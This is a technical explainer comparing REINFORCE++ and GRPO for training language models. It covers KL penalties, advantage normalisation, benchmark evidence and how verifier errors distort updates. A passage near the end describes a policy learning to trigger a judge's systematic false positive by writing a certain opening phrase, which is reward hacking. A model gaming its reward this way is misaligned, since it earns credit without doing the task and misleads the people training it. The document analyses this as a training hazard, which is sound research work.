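| Token's probability: policy / reference | Factor with k2 | Factor with k3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.50 / 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 / 0.0001 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 / 0.50 | −3.9 | −49 |

When the policy is close to the reference, k2 and k3 nearly agree. When the policy gives a token high probability and the reference gives it very low probability, k3's factor can't exceed 1, while k2's keeps growing as the gap widens. When the policy samples a token that it now gives much less probability than the reference does, k3 produces a very large correction. Such samples are rare, so these large corrections occur only occasionally, which fits Hu and colleagues' report that k3 made training fluctuate more.

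REINFORCE++ describes the k3 gradient as a linear approximation to the k2 gradient, but it is more accurate to call it the gradient of a different penalty. Averaged over the policy's samples, (1 − x) ∇log π is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises the policy for giving low probability to text the reference would write. That penalty may be desirable, but the k3 value on the training chart measures KL(π ‖ π_ref).

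The k2 loss is also incomplete, because it penalises each token only for its own distance from the reference. The plain form also penalises a token for the distance of the later tokens it led to. The k2 gradient is therefore correct for a single token with the preceding text held fixed, but not for the divergence between whole answers.

Moving the penalty also means that REINFORCE++-baseline divides only the reward by σ, whereas the plain form divides the reward and the penalty together. If the success rate on every prompt rises from 50 to 99 per cent, the standard deviation falls to a fifth, so a given difference in reward has five times as much weight relative to the same KL loss.

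Some software differs from the paper on this point. The ms-swift recipe for REINFORCE++-baseline subtracts the penalty from the reward. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.experience_maker* does the same after subtracting the group mean. According to a comment in that code, variance-reduction theory doesn't require dividing by the group's standard deviation, and k3 has a larger variance than k1.

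### Which tokens carry the advantage

The answer's reward is placed on the last token, but both the formula for Aₜ and the code give every token an advantage. For plain REINFORCE++, verl starts at the last token and works backwards, adding each token's reward to a running total and multiplying the total by the discount γ at each step. Hu's experiments set γ to 1, so the final reward reaches the first token in full. For REINFORCE++-baseline, verl copies the answer's centred reward to every token. OpenDILab uses the backward sum for both forms.

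The method would be nearly useless if only the last token received the advantage. That token is normally the marker that ends the answer, so training would change little except when the model stops.

One difference from the paper is that the code in verl computes the mean and standard deviation over tokens instead of answers, so long answers count for more. If the right answers in the example have 100 tokens each and the wrong ones 300, only a sixth of the tokens belong to right answers. The plain form's advantage then changes from +1.29 to +2.24 for right answers and from −0.77 to −0.45 for wrong ones.

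This has a stranger effect on REINFORCE++-baseline, because verl subtracts a batch mean after it has already subtracted the group means. The second subtraction would change nothing if the mean were taken over answers, since the centred rewards already average zero. But the mean over tokens is below zero when wrong answers are longer. If a third prompt is added with four wrong answers of 300 tokens each, their centred rewards are zero, but the token average over the batch is −0.12. After normalisation, each of these wrong answers has an advantage of about +0.39, so training makes them more likely when the group should give no signal.

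### How the argument for global normalisation changed

Hu posted the first version alone, in January 2025, under the subtitle "A Simple and Efficient Approach for Aligning Large Language Models". It describes only the plain form and presents it as REINFORCE with several techniques from PPO: the per-token KL penalty, clipping, mini-batches, and normalisation of rewards and advantages. Hu's main argument for the method is that it trains faster than PPO. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 70,000 samples took 42 hours, compared with 60 for PPO. Hu also claims that the method is more stable than GRPO with learned preference rewards, but reports only comparable results with rule-based ones.

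Later versions of the paper make global normalisation the central idea. They add REINFORCE++-baseline, argue that normalising within each prompt's group leads to overfitting, and support this with a proof that GRPO's advantage is biased. Their limitations section says that REINFORCE++ doesn't clearly beat GRPO when test problems resemble the training problems, that its behaviour beyond about 3,000 steps is uncertain, and that it offers no fundamentally new theory.

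### Testing the bias proof

The proof models the reward for answer i to a prompt as rᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where θ is the prompt's true average reward and the εᵢ are independent, normally distributed deviations with variance σ². The true advantage of answer i is therefore εᵢ. GRPO estimates this as Aᵢ = (εᵢ − ε̄)/D, where ε̄ is the average deviation in the group of k answers and D is the group's standard deviation. Hu and colleagues call the estimator unbiased if the average of Aᵢ, given εᵢ, equals εᵢ.

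They first show that the numerator averages (1 − 1/k) εᵢ, because each answer's reward is part of the mean that GRPO subtracts from it. Then they calculate the average squared denominator:

E{ D² | εᵢ } = ((k − 1)²/k²) σ² + ((k − 1)/k²) εᵢ²

The second term matters most because it makes the denominator depend on the reward it scales. In a group of eight, D² averages 0.875σ², but it averages 1.75σ² when answer i lies three standard deviations from the mean. A reward far from the mean therefore raises the denominator and shrinks its own advantage. According to the proof, no constant relates Aᵢ to εᵢ, so the estimator is biased.

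The proof is wrong to drop a term containing the other answers' deviations. It does so on the grounds that their sum is as likely to be positive as negative, while 1/D is always positive. But D also depends on that sum. If εᵢ is positive and the other deviations are mostly positive too, the group is more tightly bunched and D is smaller, so the positive and negative cases don't cancel. The conclusion is still correct, and can be shown much more briefly using the √(k − 1) limit from the previous section, because GRPO's advantages are bounded while a normally distributed εᵢ has no upper limit. With two answers per prompt, for example, GRPO gives +1 to the better and −1 to the worse, however far apart they are.

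GRPO's advantage is therefore biased by this definition, but so are almost all other advantage estimates. Halving every advantage counts as bias, although doubling the learning rate would undo the change. Dr. GRPO is biased because of the constant factor 1 − 1/k. REINFORCE++ is biased unless the rewards happen to have a standard deviation of 1, since in a very large batch its advantage converges to εᵢ/σ rather than εᵢ. Hu and colleagues justify the batch statistics by noting that the denominator becomes constant and the bias in the numerator vanishes as the number of samples grows. For REINFORCE++-baseline, a larger batch improves only the denominator. The numerator still uses a group mean, so with eight answers per prompt its factor stays at 7/8.

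A more useful test would ignore constant factors and check whether the scaling differs between answers or prompts. GRPO fails this test too, so that part of the argument is sound. But RLOO passes even the original test, because the average of the other answers' rewards doesn't depend on εᵢ and there is no denominator. The proof therefore counts against dividing by a group's standard deviation, but gives no reason to prefer a batch mean to a group mean.

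It also doesn't show how well a biased estimator trains. PPO's clipping biases the gradient, but REINFORCE++ uses clipping because it limits large updates. With 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO's bias amounts to the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts described in the previous section, and experiments are needed to show whether that weight hurts training.

### One wrong answer among 256

Dividing by the standard deviation of the batch instead of the group makes the denominator nearly independent of any one reward, as long as the rewards vary. In a batch of 1,024 answers, half of them right, changing one reward moves the standard deviation by less than a millionth. If all 1,024 are right, changing one reward moves it from 0 to 0.031.

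In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. The model only has to output 1 or 2, so late in training it gets most of a batch right. In their extreme example, a batch has 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, and normalisation gives the one failure an advantage of about −16.

The table assumes that the 256 answers come from 32 prompts with eight answers each.

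| Method | The wrong answer | Seven right answers to the same prompt | The other 248 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, plain | −15.97 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | −14.97 | +2.14 | 0 |
| GRPO | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.875 | +0.125 | 0 |

Subtracting the group mean barely reduces the largest advantages, because they come from dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation. When n answers are normalised together, an advantage can be as large as √(n − 1), so a larger batch raises the limit. For 0-or-1 rewards, the warning about exploding advantages therefore applies to global normalisation rather than to GRPO, whose small groups keep advantages small.

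Normalisation also makes the squared advantages in every batch sum to 256, the number of answers. Here, the plain form puts 255 of that on one answer. So even when the policy has almost nothing left to learn from a batch, the update is about as large as usual and comes almost entirely from one answer. If the verifier marked that answer wrongly, nearly the whole update comes from that mistake.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE++ collapsed at about step 150. The loss became undefined, and the model wrote garbled text up to the length limit. Their replacement, StableReinforce, sets any normalised advantage beyond ±3 to zero. It also limits the importance ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000 before computing the loss, because PPO's clipping doesn't bound the loss when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. StableReinforce trained without collapsing and reached 71.9 per cent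 on VL-RewardBench, a test of vision-language reward models.

That doesn't show that large advantages caused the collapse. Accuracy was 69.0 per cent without the advantage filter and 67.4 per cent without the limit on the ratio. Zhang and colleagues report less stable training in both cases, but neither run collapsed. Large ratios may have been the main cause, or the collapse may have required both large ratios and large advantages. Zhang and colleagues had also set the KL penalty to zero, which removed one restraint on how far the policy could move.

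The filter can remove useful training signal, which the 255-to-1 example doesn't show. If the rewards are only 0 and 1 and a fraction q of the batch is wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −√((1 − q)/q), which falls below −3 when q is less than 10 per cent. In a batch of 256, the filter keeps all the wrong answers if there are 26 but discards them all if there are 25, and the policy then learns nothing from them. On a hard dataset, where right answers are most useful, the filter discards all of them if they make up less than 10 per cent of the batch. Zhang and colleagues' rewards also included marks for format and consistency, so their threshold would have been less abrupt.

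Capping advantages at ±3 would at least keep those answers in the update. FlashREINFORCE, which OpenRLHF added in September 2026, instead avoids the small denominator. It subtracts the batch mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the one wrong answer among 256 gets an advantage of about −1.

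## Judging whether REINFORCE++ does better

Neither form of REINFORCE++ has a consistent lead over GRPO. REINFORCE++-baseline, which subtracts group means, came out slightly ahead in the few tests that included it. The plain form won some comparisons and lost others badly. Most experimenters ran each method only once, so the small differences may be noise.

### The developers' own tests

Hu and colleagues report four comparisons with GRPO. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year.

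| Test | Form | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama-3-8B | Plain | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Training on 30 AIME-24 questions, pass@16 on AIME-25 | Plain | 40.0 | 0.4 (units uncertain) |
| Logic puzzles | Plain | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics with Python, Qwen2.5-7B | Baseline | 24.10 | 22.58 |

If GRPO overfits, as Hu and colleagues argue, the chat test should show it, because a learned reward is easier to exploit than an answer key. But the scores on that test differ by only 0.1. The first version of the paper, however, found that GRPO inflated the length of chat answers more than PPO or REINFORCE++ did. It also found that, on a mathematical test with a learned reward, both REINFORCE++ and RLOO gained more reward than GRPO for the same KL divergence. RLOO uses a group baseline, so the batch mean can't explain why both methods did better than GRPO. GRPO's division by the group's standard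 deviation and its different KL penalty are more likely causes.

The two AIME figures may be in different units, so the apparent hundredfold gap between them may not be real. If each of the 30 questions gets 16 answers, pass@16 moves in steps of 3.3 percentage points and can't be 0.4 per cent. Read as a fraction, 0.4 would mean 12 of the 30 questions, or 40 per cent, which would make the methods equal. But evaluators often draw more than 16 answers and estimate pass@16 from them. With 128 answers per question, a single right answer in the whole test would give 0.4 per cent. Readers can't tell from the two figures alone which reading is correct, so the gap isn't reliable enough to quote.

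Even a real gap between the methods could reflect learning speed rather than a tendency to overfit, because a method that learns faster will also memorise 30 questions sooner. An earlier version of the paper shows training curves for a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. GRPO reached a high reward within a few hundred steps, with answers of about 600 tokens, while REINFORCE++ improved more slowly but ended higher, with answers of about 1,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's shorter answers may reflect memorisation. To separate overfitting from speed, they would have to compare the two methods at the same training reward, or each at its best checkpoint.

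The tool-use test is the only one of the four that used REINFORCE++-baseline. It also included PPO, which scored 21.85. REINFORCE++-baseline led GRPO by 1.52 points on average, but about 1.06 of those points came from one benchmark. The two methods also differ in their KL estimators, so the lead can't be credited to global normalisation alone.

In the earlier version, Hu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on about 8,000 problems, with eight answers to each of 32 questions per step, and changed only how they computed advantages. The plain form of REINFORCE++ scored 21.04 on AIME-24 and 60.47 on AMC-23, an easier competition, while GRPO scored 18.96 and 59.22. On MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, GRPO scored 73 and REINFORCE++ scored 72.

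Hu and colleagues call the competition scores pass@8, but all four match averages over 16 answers per question. If they are averages, the AIME lead is 101 correct answers to 91, out of 480 each. Random sampling of the answers alone gives this 2.1-point lead a standard error of up to 2.6 points. The MATH-500 difference is five questions out of 500.

None of these tests includes repeated training runs or error bars. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) reports averages over ten runs for modified versions of GRPO and REINFORCE++ on competition mathematics. The standard deviation between runs was mostly about 1 point at the smallest k and reached 2.9 points at the largest. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A gap of 1.52 points on one benchmark could then easily arise by chance, although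 averaging over several benchmarks may reduce the noise. The 6.4-point gap on logic puzzles is harder to attribute to chance.

### Results in favour from other experiments

The best independent evidence for the plain form of REINFORCE++ also comes from logic puzzles. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. PPO reached the highest accuracy and reward, but trained 138 per cent slower than REINFORCE++. REINFORCE++ came second and beat GRPO on nearly every measure.

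They modified the plain form by moving the KL penalty into the loss and using GRPO's k3 estimator. Their comparison with GRPO is more informative than most because both methods use the same KL penalty and differ mainly in their advantages. However, the evidence is a single set of smoothed training curves. The rewards also scored format, so a group with no right answer could still produce a GRPO update based on format alone.

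The Qwen3 experiments of Liu and colleagues in *Part I* support REINFORCE++-baseline but count against plain REINFORCE++. With 0-or-1 rewards, normalising within groups gave more stable training and higher final accuracy than normalising over the batch, as plain REINFORCE++ does, on base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Normalising over the batch often led to collapse when nearly all rewards in a batch were the same. When Liu and colleagues kept the group mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as REINFORCE++-baseline does, worked better than dividing by the group's at both model sizes.

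One of their results is hard to explain. Batch normalisation worked well again when they changed the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, but normalisation cancels that change, and these runs had no KL penalty. The recovery must therefore come from chance variation between runs or from something else in the code. The published configuration lists one random seed. If chance can decide whether training with batch normalisation collapses, it could also explain some of the other differences in the study.

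Liu and colleagues combined the group mean and batch standard deviation with a loss that gives every token equal weight, and called the result Lite PPO. It has no critic, despite the name. On the 4-billion-parameter base model, Lite PPO kept improving while GRPO and DAPO peaked and then declined quickly. That comparison changes the loss averaging as well as the advantages, so it doesn't measure either effect separately. Hu co-authored the study, which makes it less independent than the others.

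Hu and colleagues cite two more projects in favour of global normalisation: ScaleRL, a study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute, and DLER, a method for shortening answers. Both subtract a group mean before scaling by the batch, so they are evidence about REINFORCE++-baseline. The REINFORCE++ developers' summary of other people's work deserves less weight than a direct comparison.

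### Results against

The largest differences favour GRPO. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three kinds of multi-turn task: TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects; BabyAI, a simulated grid world; and questions that require a search engine.

| Model | Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 14.00 | 52.22 | 13.50 |
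| 3B | REINFORCE++ | 28.00 | 70.00 | 13.25 |
| 3B | GRPO | 75.00 | 93.33 | 25.75 |
| 7B | None | 42.00 | 66.67 | 18.75 |
| 7B | REINFORCE++ | 73.00 | 84.44 | 24.00 |
| 7B | GRPO | 83.00 | 92.22 | 34.00 |

The 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++ on all three tasks, though on TextCraft by only two tasks out of 100. Comparing models of equal size gives stronger evidence for GRPO. At 3 billion parameters, it led by 47, 23 and 12.5 points, and REINFORCE++ did not improve the model's search performance over its level before training. At 7 billion, GRPO led by between 8 and 10 points. Again there are no repeated runs, and the paper elsewhere reports a score of 89 for what appears to be the same GRPO model that scores 83 on TextCraft here. Noise of that size could reverse the two-task lead on TextCraft, but not the 47-point lead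 at 3 billion parameters.

Xi and colleagues don't say which form of REINFORCE++ they used. Their description mentions clipping and KL penalties but no group mean, which fits the plain form. They attribute the gap to noisy gradients, because REINFORCE++ learns from the total return of a long episode, whereas GRPO compares actions with "a learned baseline". But GRPO's baseline isn't learned, and GRPO also credits every token with the final outcome. It differs from the plain form here because it uses the group mean.

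The plain form also did poorly in a comparison with PPO. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on long solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They found REINFORCE++ significantly less stable than PPO, with lower training accuracy, and stopped the run early. They used the version of REINFORCE++ that Hu first published. They warn that their settings may have been poorly tuned and draw no general conclusion.

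PPO was not very stable in this setting either. With the same reward, the PPO-trained model's answers grew until they reached the length limit, and training accuracy at times dropped to almost zero. Long answers were a problem for both methods, though REINFORCE++ handled them worse.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the pattern could be explained by how each method treats prompts that the model always fails. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 35 per cent of the easiest TextCraft tasks, 7 per cent of the next level and none of the two hardest levels. Suppose a training batch has the same mix and 14 per cent of attempts succeed. The plain form then gives every failed attempt an advantage of −0.40. Those updates are useless for the 28 per cent of the batch that comes from levels the model can't solve, and subtracting a group mean would remove them.

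*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this explanation. It compares GRPO with simpler versions of REINFORCE on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but doesn't test either form of REINFORCE++. Most of GRPO's benefit came from discarding prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and little came from normalising the rewards. Plain REINFORCE without those prompts gave a good balance of reward, KL divergence and entropy. Shifting the rewards to average zero increased the KL loss and destabilised training. If the same holds for REINFORCE++, the choice between group and batch means should matter most when many groups contain only correct or only wrong answers, and the choice of standard deviation should matter less.

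But this can't be the whole explanation. REINFORCE++ raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on TextCraft from 42 to 73 per cent, even though the same calculation gives that model's failed attempts an advantage of −0.85. The updates from its many early successes may have outweighed the useless ones, but Xi and colleagues did not test this.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) also casts doubt on long tasks as the explanation. It trained search agents from Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, much like the search experiment above. REINFORCE had the highest overall accuracy. Both it and PPO trained stably, while GRPO often collapsed. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that need one search step, but worse on those that need several. The REINFORCE tested here isn't REINFORCE++. It has no baseline, so its gradients should be even noisier than those of plain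 REINFORCE++. It still trained stably, so long episodes and whole-episode returns don't by themselves make a method fail.

The two search results are compatible if updates from failures cause the trouble. Without a baseline, an answer with zero reward produces no update, so uninformative failures can't harm the model as they do in the plain form. This explanation depends on failures earning rewards close to zero, and confirming it would require an experiment that changes only the baseline.

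Long answers can also make the KL penalty large. Yeo and colleagues allowed answers of up to 14,336 tokens and set β to 0.01, ten times the value that Hu used for mathematics. If an answer has 10,000 tokens and each adds 0.01 to the KL sum, the sum is 100 and the penalty on the first token is 1.0, as large as the full reward for a correct answer. PPO used the same β, but its critic can learn to predict the remaining penalty and subtract it from the advantage. Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts only a batch-wide average, so its advantages would partly measure how many tokens are left. This may explain some of the instability, and lowering β would be a simple way to check.

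Loss averaging could also change the ranking. Liu and colleagues found that giving every token equal weight helped the 8-billion-parameter base model, but giving every answer equal weight worked better for the instruction-tuned version. A comparison between GRPO with one averaging rule and REINFORCE++ with the other could therefore favor either method, depending on the starting model. The effect may be larger in agent tasks, since failed attempts often continue until the turn limit and contain more tokens. Xi and colleagues built their framework on verl, whose plain option also computes the batch mean and standard deviation over tokens.

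Tuning could still explain nearly every result. The methods produce advantages of different sizes, so the same learning rate can be low for one and too high for another. Holding all settings fixed, as Hu and colleagues did in the Qwen2.5-Math test, controls for differences in configuration but can favour whichever method suits those settings.

For tasks with a verifier and several answers per prompt, REINFORCE++-baseline is the version to compare with GRPO. Plain REINFORCE++ is reasonable for chat, where it matched GRPO, but risky for a small model that fails most of its prompts. A useful comparison would give both methods the same KL penalty and loss averaging, tune each method's learning rate separately, and repeat the runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, each method needs about four runs for a 1.5-point difference to reach two standard errors.

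## Tracing what a wrong reward does to an update

The comparisons so far were made as if every reward were correct, but verifiers and reward models make mistakes, and the policy trains on those too. Some mistakes cancel out over many answers, but others push the policy in the same direction every time, so even a low error rate can do a lot of damage.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a checker's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) separates faults in the checker from wrong reference answers, which stay in the dataset and cause even a perfect checker to give wrong rewards.

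| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the expected REINFORCE gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise on a score | A judge's score varies from call to call | None |
| Independent flips | A flaky test run reverses one mark | Shrinks it |
| Flips shared by a group | One fault reverses every mark for a prompt | Shrinks it |
| Wrong reference answer | The key has 15, but the true answer is 12 | Points it towards 15 whenever the prompt returns |
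| Systematic judge error | The judge accepts anything with a certain opening phrase | Adds a push towards the phrase |

### Noise that averages out

Suppose the trainer sees R + η instead of the true reward R, and the noise η averages zero for every possible answer. Then

E{ (R + η) ∇log π } = E{ R ∇log π } + E{ η ∇log π } = ∇J + 0

The noise does not change the expected gradient, but it adds variance. If η has variance σ² and is independent of the answer, a gradient estimate averaged over n answers has extra variance σ² E{‖∇log π‖²}/n. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a similar result for rewards at every step. They also show that a bias b(y) adds ∇E{b} to the expected gradient, and that more rollouts do not remove this term. A constant bias leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but if a judge gives long answers higher scores, the policy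 learns to write longer answers.

If a judge's errors are independent between calls, scoring each answer twice halves the noise variance, and so does scoring twice as many answers once each. Both options use the same number of judge calls, but the extra answers also reduce ordinary sampling variance, so they are the better choice unless generating them takes too much compute.

With 0-or-1 rewards, errors are flips. Let f₊ be the false-positive rate and f₋ the false-negative rate. Right answers then earn 1 − f₋ on average and wrong ones earn f₊, so the gap between them falls from 1 to

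1 − f₊ − f₋

The baseline removes the constant f₊, so the expected Dr. GRPO gradient is multiplied by exactly this factor. With 5 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, the factor is 0.85. If the two rates sum to 100 per cent, the rewards carry no information, and above that, wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones.

GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, which the flips change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the flips multiply GRPO's gradient by (1 − f₊ − f₋) s/s̃, where s and s̃ are the standard deviations of the clean and noisy rewards for the prompt. At the same error rates, this factor is 0.85 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. It falls to 0.36 for a prompt solved 1 per cent of the time and 0.27 for one solved 99 per cent of the time, because most of the variation in those prompts'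 rewards comes from the flips. REINFORCE++-baseline has an advantage here because it divides every prompt's rewards by the same number, so flips at uniform rates shrink all prompts' gradients by the same factor.

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that GRPO with a fixed KL penalty settles at a lower success rate when rewards are noisy. Flipped rewards weaken the reward term but leave the penalty at full strength, so longer training doesn't bring the success rate up to the noise-free level.

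Now suppose one fault flips all the rewards in a group, with probability p. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, the mean becomes 1 minus the old mean, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage changes sign, so the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) derives this rule and a variant in which separate faults, each shared by the whole group, cause false positives and false negatives. In the variant, if only one fault occurs, all the rewards become equal and the group gives no signal. This case is probably the more realistic one, since a checker that can't parse the reference answer rejects all eight answers. That wastes the prompt but, with a group baseline, doesn't push the update in the wrong direction.

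### Where the simple factors fail

Independent flips and shared flips at the same rate have the same effect on each answer's expected reward but different effects on GRPO's advantages, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In a group with one right answer among eight, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 without noise. With a 10 per cent chance of a flip, its advantage averages 0.8 × 2.65 = 2.12 if the flips are shared and 1.86 if they are independent. The average is lower with independent flips mostly because false positives often cause some of the other seven answers to be rewarded too.

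Shared and independent flips differ even more when a group has no right answers. A shared flip turns eight 0s into eight 1s, so every reward still equals the group mean and the group gives no signal. Independent flips can reward some of the wrong answers and not others, which creates a false signal. The plain form of REINFORCE++ doesn't subtract a group mean, so a shared flip would make all eight wrong answers more likely.

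PPO's clipping also makes the factors inaccurate. Suppose a token's importance ratio has reached 1.3, past the limit of 1.2. With a clean advantage of +1, clipping sets the token's gradient to zero, and multiplying by any factor should leave it at zero. But if a flip makes the advantage −1, the gradient is active and lowers the token's probability. The expected gradient is therefore −p rather than zero. The factors are exact at the first gradient step on a batch, when all ratios are 1, and become less accurate as the trainer reuses the batch.

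### One false success among eight wrong answers

The most troublesome random error is a false positive on a prompt that the policy can't solve. If all eight answers are wrong and the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, there is a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that the verifier rewards at least one of them. In most of those cases it rewards exactly one. GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, as it would if the answer were correct.

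A prompt that the policy solves occasionally is not much safer. If the policy succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the verifier gives no false negatives, five of every six rewarded answers are wrong. Low success rates are common when small models train on hard problems, so a verifier that is adequate for a large model can be poor for a small one.

Global normalisation can magnify the error. Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, each with a group of eight answers. Five groups have one rewarded answer each, and the other 95 have none. In each of the five groups, subtracting the group mean gives 0.875 for the rewarded answer and −0.125 for the rest. The standard deviation of these values over the whole batch is √(0.05 × 0.875/8) = 0.074.

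| Method | Rewarded answer | Other seven in its group | Answers in the other 95 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | +11.8 | −1.69 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++, plain | +12.6 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

With a more accurate verifier, each false positive gets a larger advantage. If every answer in the batch is wrong, a false-positive rate of only about 0.6 per cent is enough to produce five such groups. At 5 per cent, the batch standard deviation is about 0.20, and a lone false success gets an advantage of only +4.3 under REINFORCE++-baseline. The lower rate produces fewer mistakes, but normalisation scales up their advantages, so they still determine the whole update. Sending the five rewarded answers to a second verifier would be a precaution that takes little extra work.

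If false positives fall on wrong answers at random, the updates they cause average to zero. But each one still moves the policy in an arbitrary direction, and a run has only a few hundred or a few thousand steps to average them out.

### What the optimiser does with a large advantage

In this batch, the REINFORCE++-baseline and GRPO gradients point in the same direction, but the first is 4.5 times as long because its advantage is +11.8 rather than +2.65. Adam partly cancels such differences in length, so the resulting step is not necessarily 4.5 times as large. If recent batches all looked like this one, the difference cancels completely. If they had more varied rewards, GRPO takes a smaller step at first, but this protection is partly temporary because its steps grow again as Adam's running average of gradient sizes falls. That takes roughly 50 steps with the decay rate of 0.98 that Plesner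 and colleagues used, and roughly 1,000 with the common default of 0.999.

Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. This offers only partial protection, because it keeps the gradient's direction, which here comes from five groups. Clipping may also not take effect, because the squared advantages still add up to the number of answers, here 800. If the answers' gradients are similar in size and mostly unrelated in direction, five huge advantages produce a gradient about as long as 800 moderate ones do. PPO's clipping acts on single tokens, but only after an earlier step on the same batch has changed their probabilities.

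### Errors that come back

The error from a wrong reference answer doesn't average out over repeated attempts, because every attempt is graded against the same wrong answer. Suppose the true answer is 12, the reference is 15, and the policy answers 12 in 40 per cent of its attempts and 15 in 30 per cent. The rewards are the same as for a correctly labelled prompt with a 30 per cent success rate, so training raises the probability of 15 and lowers the probability of other answers, including 12. If the policy never answers 15, every reward is zero. A group baseline then gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the prompt doesn't contribute to the policy gradient.

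Zhu and Kang found that random references pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy below its starting level, while references copied from the model's own mistakes did not. This contradicts the reasoning above, which implies that references copied from mistakes should be worse than random ones. One possible explanation, which their experiment doesn't test, is that random references leave almost no true successes, so the rare accidental matches supply most of the gradient, which Adam then scales up.

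Rule-based checkers also repeat their errors. A checker that rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2 will reject it every time, which is why Zhu and Kang object to simulating checker errors with random flips.

Systematic false positives are the most dangerous, because the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a judge accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase, 1 per cent of answers do so, and the policy otherwise succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate is at most about 1.4 per cent, so the formula for random flips predicts almost no harm. But the phrase always earns a reward of 1, against an average of about 0.3. Its probability rises slowly at first, because the policy seldom writes it, and then faster as the policy samples it more. In a controlled study by Gupta and Joshi, the damage followed the product of the phrase's initial frequency and its advantage over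 other answers. The policy didn't exploit a phrase that triggered the false reward only half the time, because its average reward was too low.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a simple formula undoes independent flips on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − f₊) / (1 − f₊ − f₋)

With 5 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.118 and a reward of 0 to −0.059. The average corrected reward is then 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 ≈ 1 for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

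GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Both forms of REINFORCE++ cancel it too if the flip rates are the same for every prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change GRPO's denominator. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part due to flips, and divide by the square root of what remains.

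The correction restores the average size of the signal but doesn't identify which rewards are false. It also gives more weight than GRPO does to the answer that most warrants suspicion. When only one answer in a group of eight is rewarded, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.2, compared with +2.5 from GRPO when both compute the variance with k − 1.

For Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. El Mansouri and colleagues used a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with estimated rates of 2 per cent false positives and 39 per cent false negatives, which made the multiplier 1.7. Multiplying the advantages by 1.7 has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty by that factor. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, but uncorrected training with a smaller β might have achieved the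 same gain.

The GRPO results are less convincing. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, correcting the rewards and changing the denominator raised accuracy from 76.5 to 79.1 per cent with one reward model and from 72.4 to 75.2 with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting the rewards alone, which according to their own algebra leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. With the first reward model, that run scored 72.8, 3.7 points below the uncorrected one. They take this as evidence that the correction needs both parts. But if the two runs had the same advantages, the 3.7-point difference must come from chance or from details of the code, and it is larger than either gain from the full correction.

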